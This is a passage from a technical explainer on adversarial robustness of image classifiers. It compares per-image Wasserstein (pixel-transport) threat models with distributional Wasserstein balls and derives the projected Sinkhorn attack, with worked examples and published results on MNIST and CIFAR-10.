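# Wasserstein robustness of images and of data distributions: two threat models compared

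## What is moved: brightness within an image, or images within a dataset

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or the digit 7, to a picture. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture can make a neural-network classifier give the wrong label, and researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples. A claim that a classifier resists them means little without a threat model, which is a statement of the changes an attacker may make. The most common threat model is the $\ell_p$ ball, the set of all images whose pixel-by-pixel difference from the original has an $\ell_p$ norm no larger than a fixed bound. With $p=\infty$, no pixel may change by more than that bound.

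A smaller body of work measures change by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Some papers treat a single image as the distribution. Brightness is then the mass, pixels are its possible locations, and the threat model limits how far brightness may move. Other papers treat the whole population of images as the distribution. Each image is then one location, its probability is the mass, and the threat model limits how far the population may differ from the available data. Both groups describe robustness within a "Wasserstein ball", but a guarantee for one kind of ball does not generally hold for the other.

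### The least cost of moving a distribution

The underlying mathematics is optimal transport, which began with Gaspard Monge's work of 1781 on moving earth. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, illustrate the problem with warehouses and factories. Warehouse $i$ holds $a_i$ units of a raw material, factory $j$ needs $b_j$ units, and a haulier charges $C_{ij}$ to carry one unit from $i$ to $j$. These prices are the ground cost. A transport plan is a table $P$ whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the amount that goes from $i$ to $j$. No entry may be negative, each row must add up to what the warehouse holds, and each column must add up to what the factory needs. The cheapest plan solves

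$$\min_{P\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j .$$

This is a linear programme, since the total cost and all the constraints are linear in the entries of $P$. It is also large. Two images of 28 by 28 pixels have 784 positions each, so the plan between them has 614,656 entries.

Monge required all the mass at one source to go to a single destination. The formula above comes from Leonid Kantorovich, who in 1942 allowed a source to divide its mass among several destinations. Splitting makes the problem solvable in cases where Monge's version has no solution, such as when one source has to supply two destinations. When both sides consist of the same number of equally heavy points, splitting cannot improve on the best one-to-one matching, because Peyré and Cuturi prove that some such matching is always an optimal plan.

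To turn the least cost into a distance, one starts from a distance $D_{ij}$ between positions, charges its $p$-th power, and takes the $p$-th root of the total:

$$W_p(a,b)=\Big(\min_P \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^{\,p}\,P_{ij}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\ge 1 .$$

The result is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$. It is symmetric, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and obeys the triangle inequality.

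The order decides how heavily long journeys count. Suppose all the mass sits at one point and 1 per cent of it has to go to a point 10 units away. There is only one possible plan. At order 1 the distance is $0.01\times 10=0.1$, the average journey. At order 2 it is $\sqrt{0.01\times 100}=1$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, define the distance of order infinity as the smallest achievable value of the longest journey:

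$$W_\infty(a,b)=\min_P\ \max\{D_{ij}: P_{ij}>0\}.$$

(For continuous distributions, an essential supremum, which ignores moves of probability zero, replaces the maximum.) In the example, $W_\infty$ is 10, and it would still be 10 if only a millionth of the mass moved that far. $W_p$ never falls as $p$ rises, and its limit is $W_\infty$. The objective being minimized is linear in the transport plan for finite $p$, but it is not even convex for $p = \infty$.

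### Two balls with different points in them

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, applied the Wasserstein distance within a single image. They scale an image's pixel values to be non-negative and add up to 1, so that the image can be treated as a distribution over pixel positions. In their main experiments, the ground cost is the straight-line distance between two pixels, measured in pixels, and the order is 1. The pixel-transport distance between two images is the least cost of moving brightness to turn one into the other. The image Wasserstein ball of radius $\epsilon$ around an image $x$ contains every image within pixel-transport distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. A radius of 0.1 allows 10 per cent of the brightness to move by one pixel, or 5 per cent by two.

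Wong and colleagues motivate the choice with a row of six pixels. Shifting the picture one pixel to the right is a small change in pixel transport, because brightness moves only one pixel, but a maximal one in $\ell_\infty$, because some pixels go from one extreme to the other. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in $\ell_\infty$ but a large one in pixel transport, because brightness from the left has to travel halfway across the image. The $\ell_\infty$ ball therefore suits faint noise, and the image Wasserstein ball suits small shifts, rotations and distortions.

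Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, apply the Wasserstein distance to data distributions rather than to single images. Their ball is centered on the data-generating distribution $P_0$ and contains every distribution $P$ with $W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho$, where $W_c$ is the least average cost of turning $P_0$ into $P$. In their experiments with image classifiers, the ground cost is the squared $\ell_2$ distance between two whole images. They do not take the square root of the average cost, so $\rho$ is in squared units, and $\rho=0.04$ corresponds to a $W_2$ distance of 0.2.

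| | Image Wasserstein ball | Distributional Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| A point is | a pixel position | a whole image, usually with its label |
| The mass is | brightness, scaled to total 1 | probability, $1/n$ for each of $n$ images |
| The ground cost compares | two pixel positions | two whole images |
| The centre is | one original image | a reference distribution, often the available data |
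| The budget belongs to | each image separately | the dataset as a whole |

The distributional ball has a longer history outside adversarial robustness. It is a standard set in distributionally robust optimization, which seeks decisions whose expected loss is acceptable under the worst distribution in a given set. Kuhn and colleagues call the search for that worst distribution "nature's subproblem". Nature is a better description of the opponent here than an attacker who alters an image, because the usual worry is that a finite sample misrepresents the true distribution. The radius can shrink as more data arrive.

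One alternative to the Wasserstein ball is to bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far probabilities change in proportion. With such a bound around a sample, the opponent can only reweight the images in the sample. Sinha and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein ball because it also includes distributions on images that never occurred in the data, such as adversarial examples.

### Four pixels by hand

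One-row images of four pixels are enough to show how the two distances come apart. Let

$$A=(1,0,0,0),\quad A'=(0,1,0,0),\quad A''=(0,0,1,0),\quad B=(0,0,0,1).$$

Each image has a single bright pixel. Turning $A$ into $A'$ moves all its brightness one position, so the pixel-transport distance is 1. Turning $A$ into $A''$ moves it two positions, so the distance is 2. The $\ell_2$ distance is $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$ in both cases, because one pixel drops from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, and the formula doesn't depend on how far apart they are.

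If a dataset is half $A$ and half $B$, and we replace $A$ by $A'$, there are two equally weighted points on each side, so it suffices to compare the two one-to-one matchings. With pixel transport as the ground cost and order 1, sending $A$ to $A'$ and leaving $B$ in place gives $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0=0.5$, while sending $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $A'$ gives $\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times2=2.5$. The dataset therefore moves by 0.5. For $A''$, the two totals are 1.0 and 2.0, so the dataset moves by 1.0. With $\ell_2$ as the ground cost, leaving $B$ in place again gives the smaller total, and the dataset moves by $\tfrac12\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with either replacement.

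| Replacement | Pixel transport, one image | $\ell_2$, one image | Dataset $W_1$, pixel-transport cost | Dataset $W_1$, $\ell_2$ cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ becomes $A'$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| $A$ becomes $A''$ | 2 | 1.41 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

The value 0.71 repeats because any two different images among these four are $\sqrt2$ apart in $\ell_2$. When the ground cost is the same for every change, the Wasserstein distance is a multiple of the total variation distance, which measures only how much probability has moved. Real photographs are less extreme, but for them too, a Wasserstein distance between datasets reflects movement inside the image only if its ground cost does. The squared $\ell_2$ cost of Sinha and colleagues also gives the same value for both replacements, $\tfrac12\times2=1$.

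The other difference appears if every $A$ turns into $B$ and every $B$ into $A$. Each image changes by a pixel-transport distance of 3, the largest possible in a row of four, so an attacker with a budget of 2 per image could not make the swap. But the dataset is still half $A$ and half $B$, so as an unlabelled distribution it has not moved, whatever the ground cost.

Labels repair this. Suppose the label of $A$ is "left" and the label of $B$ is "right", and the swap changes the pictures but leaves the labels in place. The dataset now contains $B$ labelled "left" and $A$ labelled "right", which is a disaster for any classifier trained on the original. To register the difference, Sinha and colleagues let a point be a pair of an image $x$ and a label $y$, with the ground cost

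$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=c_x(x,x')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

The last term is zero when the labels agree and infinite when they differ, so a plan can no longer produce the swap by leaving the pictures in place and exchanging their labels. It has to move "left" mass from $A$ to $B$ and "right" mass from $B$ to $A$. With pixel transport as $c_x$, the dataset then moves a distance of 3. If changing a label instead carried a finite penalty $\kappa$, the distance would be the smaller of $\kappa$ and 3.

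An infinite transport cost for label changes limits claims about shifted data. No mass can move between labels, so every distribution in the ball has the same class proportions as the reference. If a system trained on half "left" images meets 60 per cent "left" images, the distance is infinite, and no ball of finite radius contains that shift. Sinha and colleagues mention that an infinite cost can also be used to narrow the threat deliberately: applied to changes outside a small region of the image, it restricts the opponent to that region.

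### One budget for each image, or one for all

The difference in the last row of the comparison of the two balls has the largest practical effect, and the four-pixel images show how large it is. Suppose a classifier compares the total brightness of the two left pixels with that of the two right pixels and picks the brighter side. To fool it on $A$, an attacker must move just over half of the brightness from the first pixel to the third, at a transport cost of just over $\tfrac12\times2=1$. $B$ is the mirror image of $A$, so fooling the classifier on $B$ has the same transport cost.

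If the attacker can move each image by at most 0.9, every attack fails and accuracy stays at 100 per cent. If the attacker can instead choose any distribution within an order-1 Wasserstein distance of 0.9 from the labelled dataset, with pixel transport as the ground cost, the limit applies to the average over the dataset. The attacker can then leave a little over a tenth of the probability in place and move the rest just over 1, which is far enough to cross the boundary. Accuracy falls to just above 10 per cent. This worst case splits the mass at $A$ and $B$, as Kantorovich's formulation permits. If the attacker had to supply two actual images, only one could cross the boundary within the limit, and accuracy would be 50 per cent.

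Sinha and colleagues state the general relation. For test examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ with empirical distribution $\widehat P$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how wrong the classifier is,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z:\,c(z,Z_i)\le\rho}\ell(z)\ \le\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\widehat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)].$$

On the left, each example has its own budget $\rho$, while on the right only the average movement is limited to $\rho$. If every example moves by at most $\rho$, the average does too, so the opponent on the right can copy anything the opponent on the left does. A bound on the right-hand side therefore also bounds the average per-image damage for the same ground cost and radius. A bound on the per-image damage does not bound the right-hand side, which can be much larger, as the jump from no errors to nearly 90 per cent shows. The inequality does not apply to two balls with different ground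 costs, as is usual when one paper moves brightness and the other compares whole images in $\ell_2$.

### Attacks, training and certificates

Researchers usually find adversarial examples by projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from the original image or a random point in the allowed set. It repeatedly computes how the loss responds to each pixel, takes a step that raises the loss, and returns to the nearest image in the allowed set if the step has left it. This return step, called projection, is easy for an $\ell_\infty$ ball because it only requires clipping each pixel to its permitted range. Projecting onto the image Wasserstein ball is itself an optimization problem, and Wong and colleagues devised the projected Sinkhorn algorithm to solve it approximately.

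Adversarial training runs such an attack on each training image, then updates the network on the perturbed image with the correct label. Wong and colleagues describe this as a heuristic that works well in practice.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on true robustness, sometimes a loose one, because an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. Wong and colleagues recall that other researchers broke many of the defences submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 before the reviewers had finished. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from rectified linear units, the most common building block, so a fast attack is not guaranteed to find it.

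A certificate is a proof, sometimes one that holds with a stated probability, that nothing in the allowed set does more than a stated harm. A certificate for an image ball guarantees that no image within $\epsilon$ of a particular image receives a different label. A certificate for a distributional ball bounds an average. Sinha and colleagues, for example, bound the worst expected loss over all distributions within $\rho$ of $P_0$, with high probability over the draw of the training data. Such a bound can hold even if an invisible change to some particular image makes the classifier fail, because one image in a large population contributes almost nothing to the average. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular scan could have fooled the system needs the first kind of certificate. The second kind is more relevant to how much the error rate could rise with a new scanner, provided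 the ground cost reflects what scanners do to images.

### Where the confusion comes from

Much of the overlap between the two lines of work is in vocabulary. Both use a Wasserstein ball with a radius, and both offer adversarial training as the remedy. Both also use the term "Sinkhorn". The Sinkhorn iteration is a fast approximate method for optimal transport that Marco Cuturi brought into machine learning in 2013. It adds an entropy term to the problem, then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table to produce a transport plan. Wong and colleagues adapt it to plans between the pixels of two images, while Kuhn and colleagues mention "Sinkhorn ambiguity sets", which are sets of distributions over data.

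The training procedures are also similar. The algorithm of Sinha and colleagues perturbs individual examples rather than the distribution as a whole. It draws one example, looks for a nearby version with a higher loss, and updates the network on that version, much as adversarial training with PGD does. The two methods differ in how they keep the perturbed example close to the original. PGD enforces a hard limit for every image, whereas their method subtracts a penalty proportional to the transport cost, so an image may move further than others if the move raises its loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

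There is also a mathematical reason, and it is a good one. At order infinity the distinction between the two budgets disappears. *Better Safe Than Sorry*, a paper on defending against poisoned training data, states the result as a lemma, which it credits to earlier work by Staib and Jegelka and by Zhu and colleagues. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) the average loss under the worst perturbation of each image within $\epsilon$ equals the worst expected loss over a $W_\infty$ ball of distributions:

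$$\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]=\max_{\mathcal D':\,W_\infty(\mathcal D,\mathcal D')\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D'}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

The equality holds because $W_\infty$ limits the largest distance any image moves, so every image in the shifted dataset must lie within $\epsilon$ of the image it came from. Conversely, replacing each image with the worst image within $\epsilon$ of it produces a dataset inside the ball. The equality also requires that labels don't change. *Adversarial flows* (2024) ensures this with a transport distance that acts like $W_\infty$ on the inputs and is infinite if any mass moves between labels.

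Ordinary adversarial training is therefore a form of distributionally robust optimization. The argument holds for any distance $d$ between images, including pixel transport. An attack that keeps every image in its own image Wasserstein ball is equivalent to a shift of the dataset within a $W_\infty$ ball whose ground cost is the pixel-transport distance, so one Wasserstein distance is nested inside another. In the four-pixel example, replacing $A$ by $A'$ moves the dataset by 1 in this nested distance and replacing $A$ by $A''$ moves it by 2, the same distances as for the single image.

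The equality does not carry over to the balls that papers on distributional robustness certify. The ball of Sinha and colleagues differs from the nested one in its order, which is finite and so lets images share a budget, and in its ground cost, which compares whole images by squared $\ell_2$ distance. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter address the possible confusion in their survey of earlier work, where they call the paper by Sinha and colleagues "relevant but orthogonal" to their own. They explain that Sinha and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to perturb the underlying data distribution, while they use it as an attack model for each example. "Orthogonal" is a fair description of the two papers but too strong for the two ideas, since changing the order and the ground cost turns one into the other.

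## The projected Sinkhorn attack on single images

Wong and colleagues attack a single image with ordinary PGD and change only the return step. Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label, $\ell$ the classifier's loss and $\eta$ the step size. One round of the attack starts from the current image $x^{(t)}$ and computes

$$w=x^{(t)}+\arg\max_{\|v\|\le\eta}v^\top\nabla\ell(x^{(t)},y),\qquad x^{(t+1)}=\arg\min_{z\in\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)}\|w-z\|_2^2 ,$$

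where $\mathcal B(x,\epsilon)$ is the image Wasserstein ball. The first formula picks, among all changes of limited size, the one that raises the loss fastest. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, that means adding $\eta$ wherever more brightness raises the loss and subtracting $\eta$ wherever less brightness does. The resulting image $w$ usually lies outside the ball, and the second formula replaces it with the nearest image inside.

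"Nearest" here means nearest in Euclidean distance. The attack therefore uses pixel transport to define the allowed images and Euclidean distance to choose which of them to return to. It projects the rescaled image and then restores the original total brightness.

### Why exact projection is too slow

Wu (2020), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, points out that merely checking whether an image lies in the ball means solving a large linear programme. Projection is harder, because the image $z$ is itself unknown. The solver has to find $z$ together with a transport plan $P$ that reaches it within the budget:

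$$\min_{z\ge0,\;P\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=x_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=z_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}\le\epsilon .$$

The row totals make the plan start from the original image, the column totals make it end at $z$, and the last constraint caps its transport cost. The problem is a quadratic programme, with a squared objective and linear constraints. General-purpose solvers can handle such programmes, but this one has $n^2$ plan entries for an image of $n$ pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels needs 1,048,576 entries for each of its three channels, even if brightness may not move between channels.

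PGD computes a new projection at every step. Fifty steps on each of 10,000 test images would take half a million projections, and adversarial training would repeat these projections on the training images in every pass through the data. Wong and colleagues say the exact solution takes too much computation to be practical for this use, so they solve a slightly different problem.

### From the quadratic programme to three updates

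The change consists of one extra term in the objective:

$$\tfrac12\|w-z\|_2^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}.$$

The sum is the negative of the plan's entropy, and it is lowest when the plan spreads mass over many entries. In the original problem, the objective depends on the plan only through $z$, so there can be many optimal plans. The entropy term makes the optimal plan unique and gives it a simple formula. A large $\lambda$ makes this term small and the answer more accurate.

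To find the formula, multiply the objective by $\lambda$ and attach a Lagrange multiplier, or dual variable, to each constraint. A multiplier acts as a price for violating its constraint. The row totals get prices $\alpha_i$, the column totals get prices $\beta_j$, and the transport budget gets a single price $\psi\ge0$:

$$L=\tfrac\lambda2\|w-z\|_2^2+\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\log P_{ij}+\psi\Big(\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\epsilon\Big)+\sum_i\alpha_i\Big(x_i-\sum_jP_{ij}\Big)+\sum_j\beta_j\Big(z_j-\sum_iP_{ij}\Big).$$

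At the optimum, the derivatives of $L$ with respect to $P_{ij}$ and $z_j$ are zero. The first condition is $\log P_{ij}+1+\psi C_{ij}-\alpha_i-\beta_j=0$, and the second is $\lambda(z_j-w_j)+\beta_j=0$. They give

$$P_{ij}=e^{\alpha_i}\,e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\,e^{\beta_j},\qquad z_j=w_j-\frac{\beta_j}{\lambda}.$$

This is where the method saves its work. The whole plan now follows from $2n+1$ prices, which for an image of 28 by 28 pixels means 1,569 unknowns in place of 614,656 plan entries. Substituting both expressions back into $L$ leaves a function of the prices alone, the dual:

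$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi)=-\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|\beta\|_2^2-\psi\epsilon+\alpha^\top x+\beta^\top w-\sum_{i,j}e^{\alpha_i}e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}e^{\beta_j}.$$

The dual function is concave, and the dual variables that maximize it determine the solution to the regularized projection. The algorithm maximizes the function by updating one group of variables at a time while holding the others fixed.

For $\alpha$, setting the derivative to zero gives

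$$\alpha_i=\log x_i-\log\sum_j e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}e^{\beta_j}.$$

This update rescales each row of the plan so that its total equals the brightness of the original pixel. The ordinary Sinkhorn iteration rescales the rows in the same way, then rescales the columns to match a second, known image.

Here the second image is the unknown $z$, so the column step needs something else. Write $s_j=\sum_i e^{\alpha_i}e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$. The derivative with respect to $\beta_j$ is zero when

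$$\beta_j+\lambda s_j e^{\beta_j}=\lambda w_j .$$

The unknown appears both on its own and in an exponent, and no combination of ordinary logarithms and powers will isolate it. The Lambert W function does. It inverts $u\mapsto ue^u$: for a non-negative number $t$, it returns the $u$ for which $ue^u=t$. Its value at $e$ is 1, for example, because $1\cdot e^1=e$. Writing the function as $\omega$, to keep it apart from the Wasserstein distance, and substituting $u=\lambda s_je^{\beta_j}$ turns the equation into $ue^u=\lambda s_je^{\lambda w_j}$, so

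$$\beta_j=\lambda w_j-\omega\big(\lambda s_j e^{\lambda w_j}\big).$$

The budget price $\psi$ has no such closed form. Its derivative is the cost of the current plan minus the budget, and its second derivative is $-\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2P_{ij}$. A Newton step, which divides the first by the second to estimate where the derivative reaches zero, therefore reads

$$\psi\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \psi+\frac{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}P_{ij}-\epsilon}{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}^2P_{ij}}\Big).$$

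The multiplier on the transport cost rises if the plan's cost exceeds the budget, which shrinks the entries that move mass over long distances, and falls if the cost is below the budget. The cut-off at zero follows the version of the algorithm in the appendix of *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020).

The algorithm repeats the three updates until the dual objective no longer rises appreciably, then computes the projected image as $z=w-\beta/\lambda$. In *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) found that, at the original settings, each projection took an average of between 80 and 92 rounds of updates for handwritten digits and 33 for small colour photographs. They also found that evaluating the Lambert function, which the software does with its own root-finding routine, took a little over a quarter of each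 round's running time.

### A two-pixel projection by hand

Suppose a two-pixel image has all its brightness in the first pixel, so $x=(1,0)$, and the budget is $\epsilon=0.1$. If the gradient step produces $w=(0.7,0.3)$, it moves 30 per cent of the brightness by one pixel. The budget allows only 10 per cent to move that far, so the exact projection is $z=(0.9,0.1)$.

With $\lambda=10$, the updates converge to $\alpha_1\approx2.895$, $\beta=(-2,2)$ and $\psi\approx6.197$. The second pixel is black, so it has no mass to move and $e^{\alpha_2}=0$. The plan then keeps $e^{2.895-1-2}\approx0.9$ in the first pixel and moves $e^{2.895-6.197-1+2}\approx0.1$ to the second, as it should. For the second pixel, the argument of the Lambert function is about $e$, so the function returns 1. The update again gives $\beta_2=10\times0.3-1=2$, which confirms that the updates have converged.

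The recovered image is $z=(0.7+0.2,\ 0.3-0.2)=(0.9,0.1)$, which is the exact answer. Each $\beta_j/\lambda$ is the part of the gradient step's change to the brightness of pixel $j$ that the projection removes to stay within the budget.

The regularized projection can change an image that already satisfies the constraint. If $w=x=(1,0)$, the exact projection leaves the image unchanged, but the regularized one moves a fraction $t$ of the brightness to the second pixel, because a transport plan with two non-zero entries has higher entropy than a plan with one. Without a budget, $t$ would solve $2\lambda t=\log\frac{1-t}{t}$. At $\lambda=10$ the solution is about 0.106, so the projection uses the whole budget of 0.1. At $\lambda=1000$ the solution is about 0.003.

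### What the entropy term does to a real image

Even at $\lambda=1000$, the distortion is larger in a real image than in the two-pixel example. When a total brightness of 1 is spread over hundreds of pixels, each pixel holds very little, so the squared differences between two such images are tiny. The entropy term does not shrink in the same way. Wu and colleagues work through an evenly grey image of $n$ pixels with $w=x$. The squared term can be exactly zero in this case, but the plan that leaves everything in place has the worst possible entropy, so the entropy term dominates the objective.

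On such an image, neighbouring pixels can swap brightness with no visible effect. The swaps raise the entropy of the plan and add to its cost. Away from the borders, the regularized projection will use the full budget on exchanges that cancel out and leave the image unchanged. The budget limits the cost of the plan that the algorithm finds, which may be far higher than the minimum cost of transport between the two images.

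Wong and colleagues note that the error cannot put the projected image outside the ball. The true pixel-transport distance is at most the cost of the plan, which stays within the budget. But the image may end up much too far inside. Wu and colleagues tested this on two random images of 20 by 20 pixels, 0.797 apart. An exact projection of one onto the ball of radius 0.5 around the other should end at distance 0.5. The projected Sinkhorn algorithm ended between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the weight of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the image was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

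A larger $\lambda$ reduces the error but requires more rounds. In the same test, at radius 0.5, the number of rounds rose from 28 to 205 as increasing $\lambda$ shrank the entropy term. Shrinking it further caused numerical failures, because the exponentials in the updates contain $\lambda w_j$ and overflow when $\lambda$ is too large.

The inward pull hinders an attacker most when the steps are small, because each projection then undoes much of the last step and the image stays near the centre of the ball. Wu and colleagues found that the attack barely lowered accuracy with small steps and needed very large ones to make progress.

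### Local transport plans

The three updates still sum over all pairs of pixels, so the number of operations per round is proportional to $n^2$. Wong and colleagues reduce this number by using a local transport plan, in which a pixel may send brightness only to positions in a $k\times k$ window centered on itself. They use $k=5$, which gives each pixel 25 possible destinations, including its own position.

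The work per round falls from $O(n^2)$ to $O(nk^2)$. With $k=5$, an image of 28 by 28 pixels has at most 19,600 plan entries instead of 614,656, about 31 times fewer. The gain grows with the image, because doubling both sides multiplies the work by 4 instead of 16. The factor $e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$ depends only on the offset between two pixels, so each sum can be computed by sliding the same table of 25 weights across the image.

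Adversarial examples found using only local transport plans remain valid, because any image that a local plan can reach within the budget is also within the budget when all plans are allowed. However, the attack may miss images that require moving pixel mass farther than a local plan allows.

Hu and colleagues observe that a 5-by-5 plan limits the translations an attack can model to two pixels. If a picture shifts three columns to the right without losing anything at the edge, the average position of its brightness also shifts by three columns. A 5-by-5 plan moves no brightness more than two columns, so it cannot shift the average by three.

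An attacker moving only a little brightness can sometimes get around the window by relaying it in short steps. To move brightness from one pixel to another six columns away, the attacker can move it two columns, then move an equal amount from that pixel two columns further, and repeat this once more. The intermediate pixels end as bright as they began, and the total cost is the same as for one direct move, because the steps lie on a straight line and the ground cost is plain distance. The relay works only if the intermediate pixels have enough brightness to pass on. The black background of a handwritten digit has none, so the window restricts attacks on digits more than attacks on photographs.

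### What a radius means in pixels

The radius is the average distance in pixels that brightness may move, counting brightness that stays put as distance zero. A radius of 0.1 therefore allows 10 per cent of the brightness to move by one pixel. Wu and colleagues express the same limit without rescaling the image, as $\epsilon$ times the sum of its pixel values.

The amount of light the attack can move at a given radius depends on the image's total brightness. If a digit is as bright in total as 100 fully white pixels, a radius of 0.1 lets the attack move ten white pixels' worth of light by one pixel. A 32 by 32 pixel photograph at half brightness has a total of 512 units in each colour channel, so the same radius lets the attack move 51.2 units by one pixel in each channel.

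Shifting a whole picture by one pixel costs exactly 1, provided nothing falls off the edge. Moving every bit of brightness one position is one way to do it, and no plan can do it for less, because the average position has to move by one pixel. A ball of radius 0.1 is therefore far too small to contain a one-pixel shift. Hu and colleagues measured the cost of familiar distortions on handwritten digits, averaged over the test set:

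| Distortion of a handwritten digit | Pixel-transport distance |
|---|---|
| Shift by 5 per cent of the width, about one pixel | 1.0 |
| Shift by 10 per cent of the width | 2.2 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 0.5 |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 1.5 |
| Gaussian blur, three pixels wide | 0.3 |
| Gaussian blur, seven pixels wide | 1.6 |

Part of the argument for this threat model was that it covers shifts and rotations. A radius of 1 covers a small shift or slight rotation of a digit, but a radius of 0.1 covers only a fraction of such a change.

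A small ball still allows fine-grained noise. For example, adding a checkerboard pattern to the half-bright photograph raises every second pixel by 0.1 and lowers its neighbour by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. In each channel, this moves 0.1 units from each of 512 pixels to a neighbour. That is 51.2 units moved by one pixel, exactly the budget at radius 0.1. A change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The ball thus excludes broad changes of shading, which move brightness a long way, but allows substantial noise if the gains and losses are next to each other.

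### Results on digits and small photographs

Wong and colleagues ran the attack on two standard datasets, MNIST (28 by 28 pixel images of white handwritten digits on black) and CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes). Brightness could move only within its own colour channel. The plans were 5 by 5, and $\lambda$ was 1000 for MNIST and 3000 for CIFAR-10. Each step changed the pixels by up to 0.1, according to the sign of the gradient, before projection.

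They attacked an ordinarily trained network on each dataset, a convolutional network for MNIST and a residual network for CIFAR-10. They also attacked models that earlier work had trained to be certifiably robust in a small $\ell_\infty$ ball, and models they trained adversarially against their own attack. For MNIST, they added a network that first binarizes the image, rounding each pixel to black or white.

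On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a radius of 0.1 was enough to reduce accuracy from 94.7 to 3 per cent. The attack needed larger radii on MNIST. When Wu and colleagues reran it at its original settings, the ordinary network still classified 40.1 per cent of the digits correctly at radius 0.5. *Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019), the notes published with their code, lists the accuracy of all the models. The table combines these figures with more precise ones from the paper.

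| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.7% | 3% | 99% | 4% |
| Certified against $\ell_\infty$ changes | 66% | 61% | 98% | 48% |
| Adversarial training on this attack | 80.7% | 76% | 97% | 86% |
| Binarized input | not tested | not tested | 99% | 14% |

The certified CIFAR-10 model lost only 5 percentage points of accuracy, although it was not trained for this threat. Its certificate does not cover the Wasserstein ball, so the 61 per cent is only its accuracy under this one attack. The loss may be small partly because the ball includes fine-grained noise, which is the kind of change $\ell_\infty$ training concentrates on. Much less robustness carried over on MNIST, where the radius was ten times as large and the $\ell_\infty$ model lost half its accuracy. Wong and colleagues conclude that some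 robustness transfers, but not all. They also tried to adapt existing certification methods to the Wasserstein ball, but the resulting bounds were vacuous.

Binarization shows the difference between the $\ell_\infty$ and Wasserstein threats most plainly. It works well as a defence on digits under a small $\ell_\infty$ bound, because a white pixel that turns slightly grey rounds back to white. A Wasserstein attacker can move nearly all the light from one white pixel to a dark neighbour, which flips both pixels after rounding even though the light has moved only a short distance.

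Adversarial training performed best under attack on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack at radius 0.1 by 73 percentage points but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 14 points. According to Wu and colleagues, the radius used in training varied between 0.01 and 0.38 for CIFAR-10 and between 0.1 and 2.1 for MNIST.

Wong and colleagues observed that an $\ell_\infty$ attack on a digit scatters changes over the empty background, while their perturbations followed the strokes. They took this as a sign that the Wasserstein metric captures the structure of the image. The metric does explain why the black background far from the digit stays unchanged, since it has no brightness to move and is too far from the digit to receive any. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest of the pattern to the entropy term, which makes each pixel spread its brightness over its neighbours. This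 spreading has no net effect in flat regions but carries light outwards across edges, so the perturbation traces the outlines. With a very small entropy term, they found perturbations that changed only a few pixels and did not trace the outlines. When they increased the term in their own attack, the outlines reappeared.

These measurements date from 2019, and there are now stronger attacks. Wu and colleagues attacked the same ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a radius of only 0.005. The projected Sinkhorn attack at its best workable setting left it with 65.6 per cent accuracy, and their own attack left it with 3.4 per cent. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes an attack that avoids the Sinkhorn projection and ran about 160 times faster in first experiments, with perturbations about 1.2 times as large. The finding that ordinary networks fail at radius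 0.1 still holds, since a stronger attack can only confirm it. The figures of 61, 76 and 86 per cent are less reliable, because they are upper bounds on robustness and such bounds are too high when the attack uses only part of its budget.

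## Corrections to the image threat model and stronger attacks

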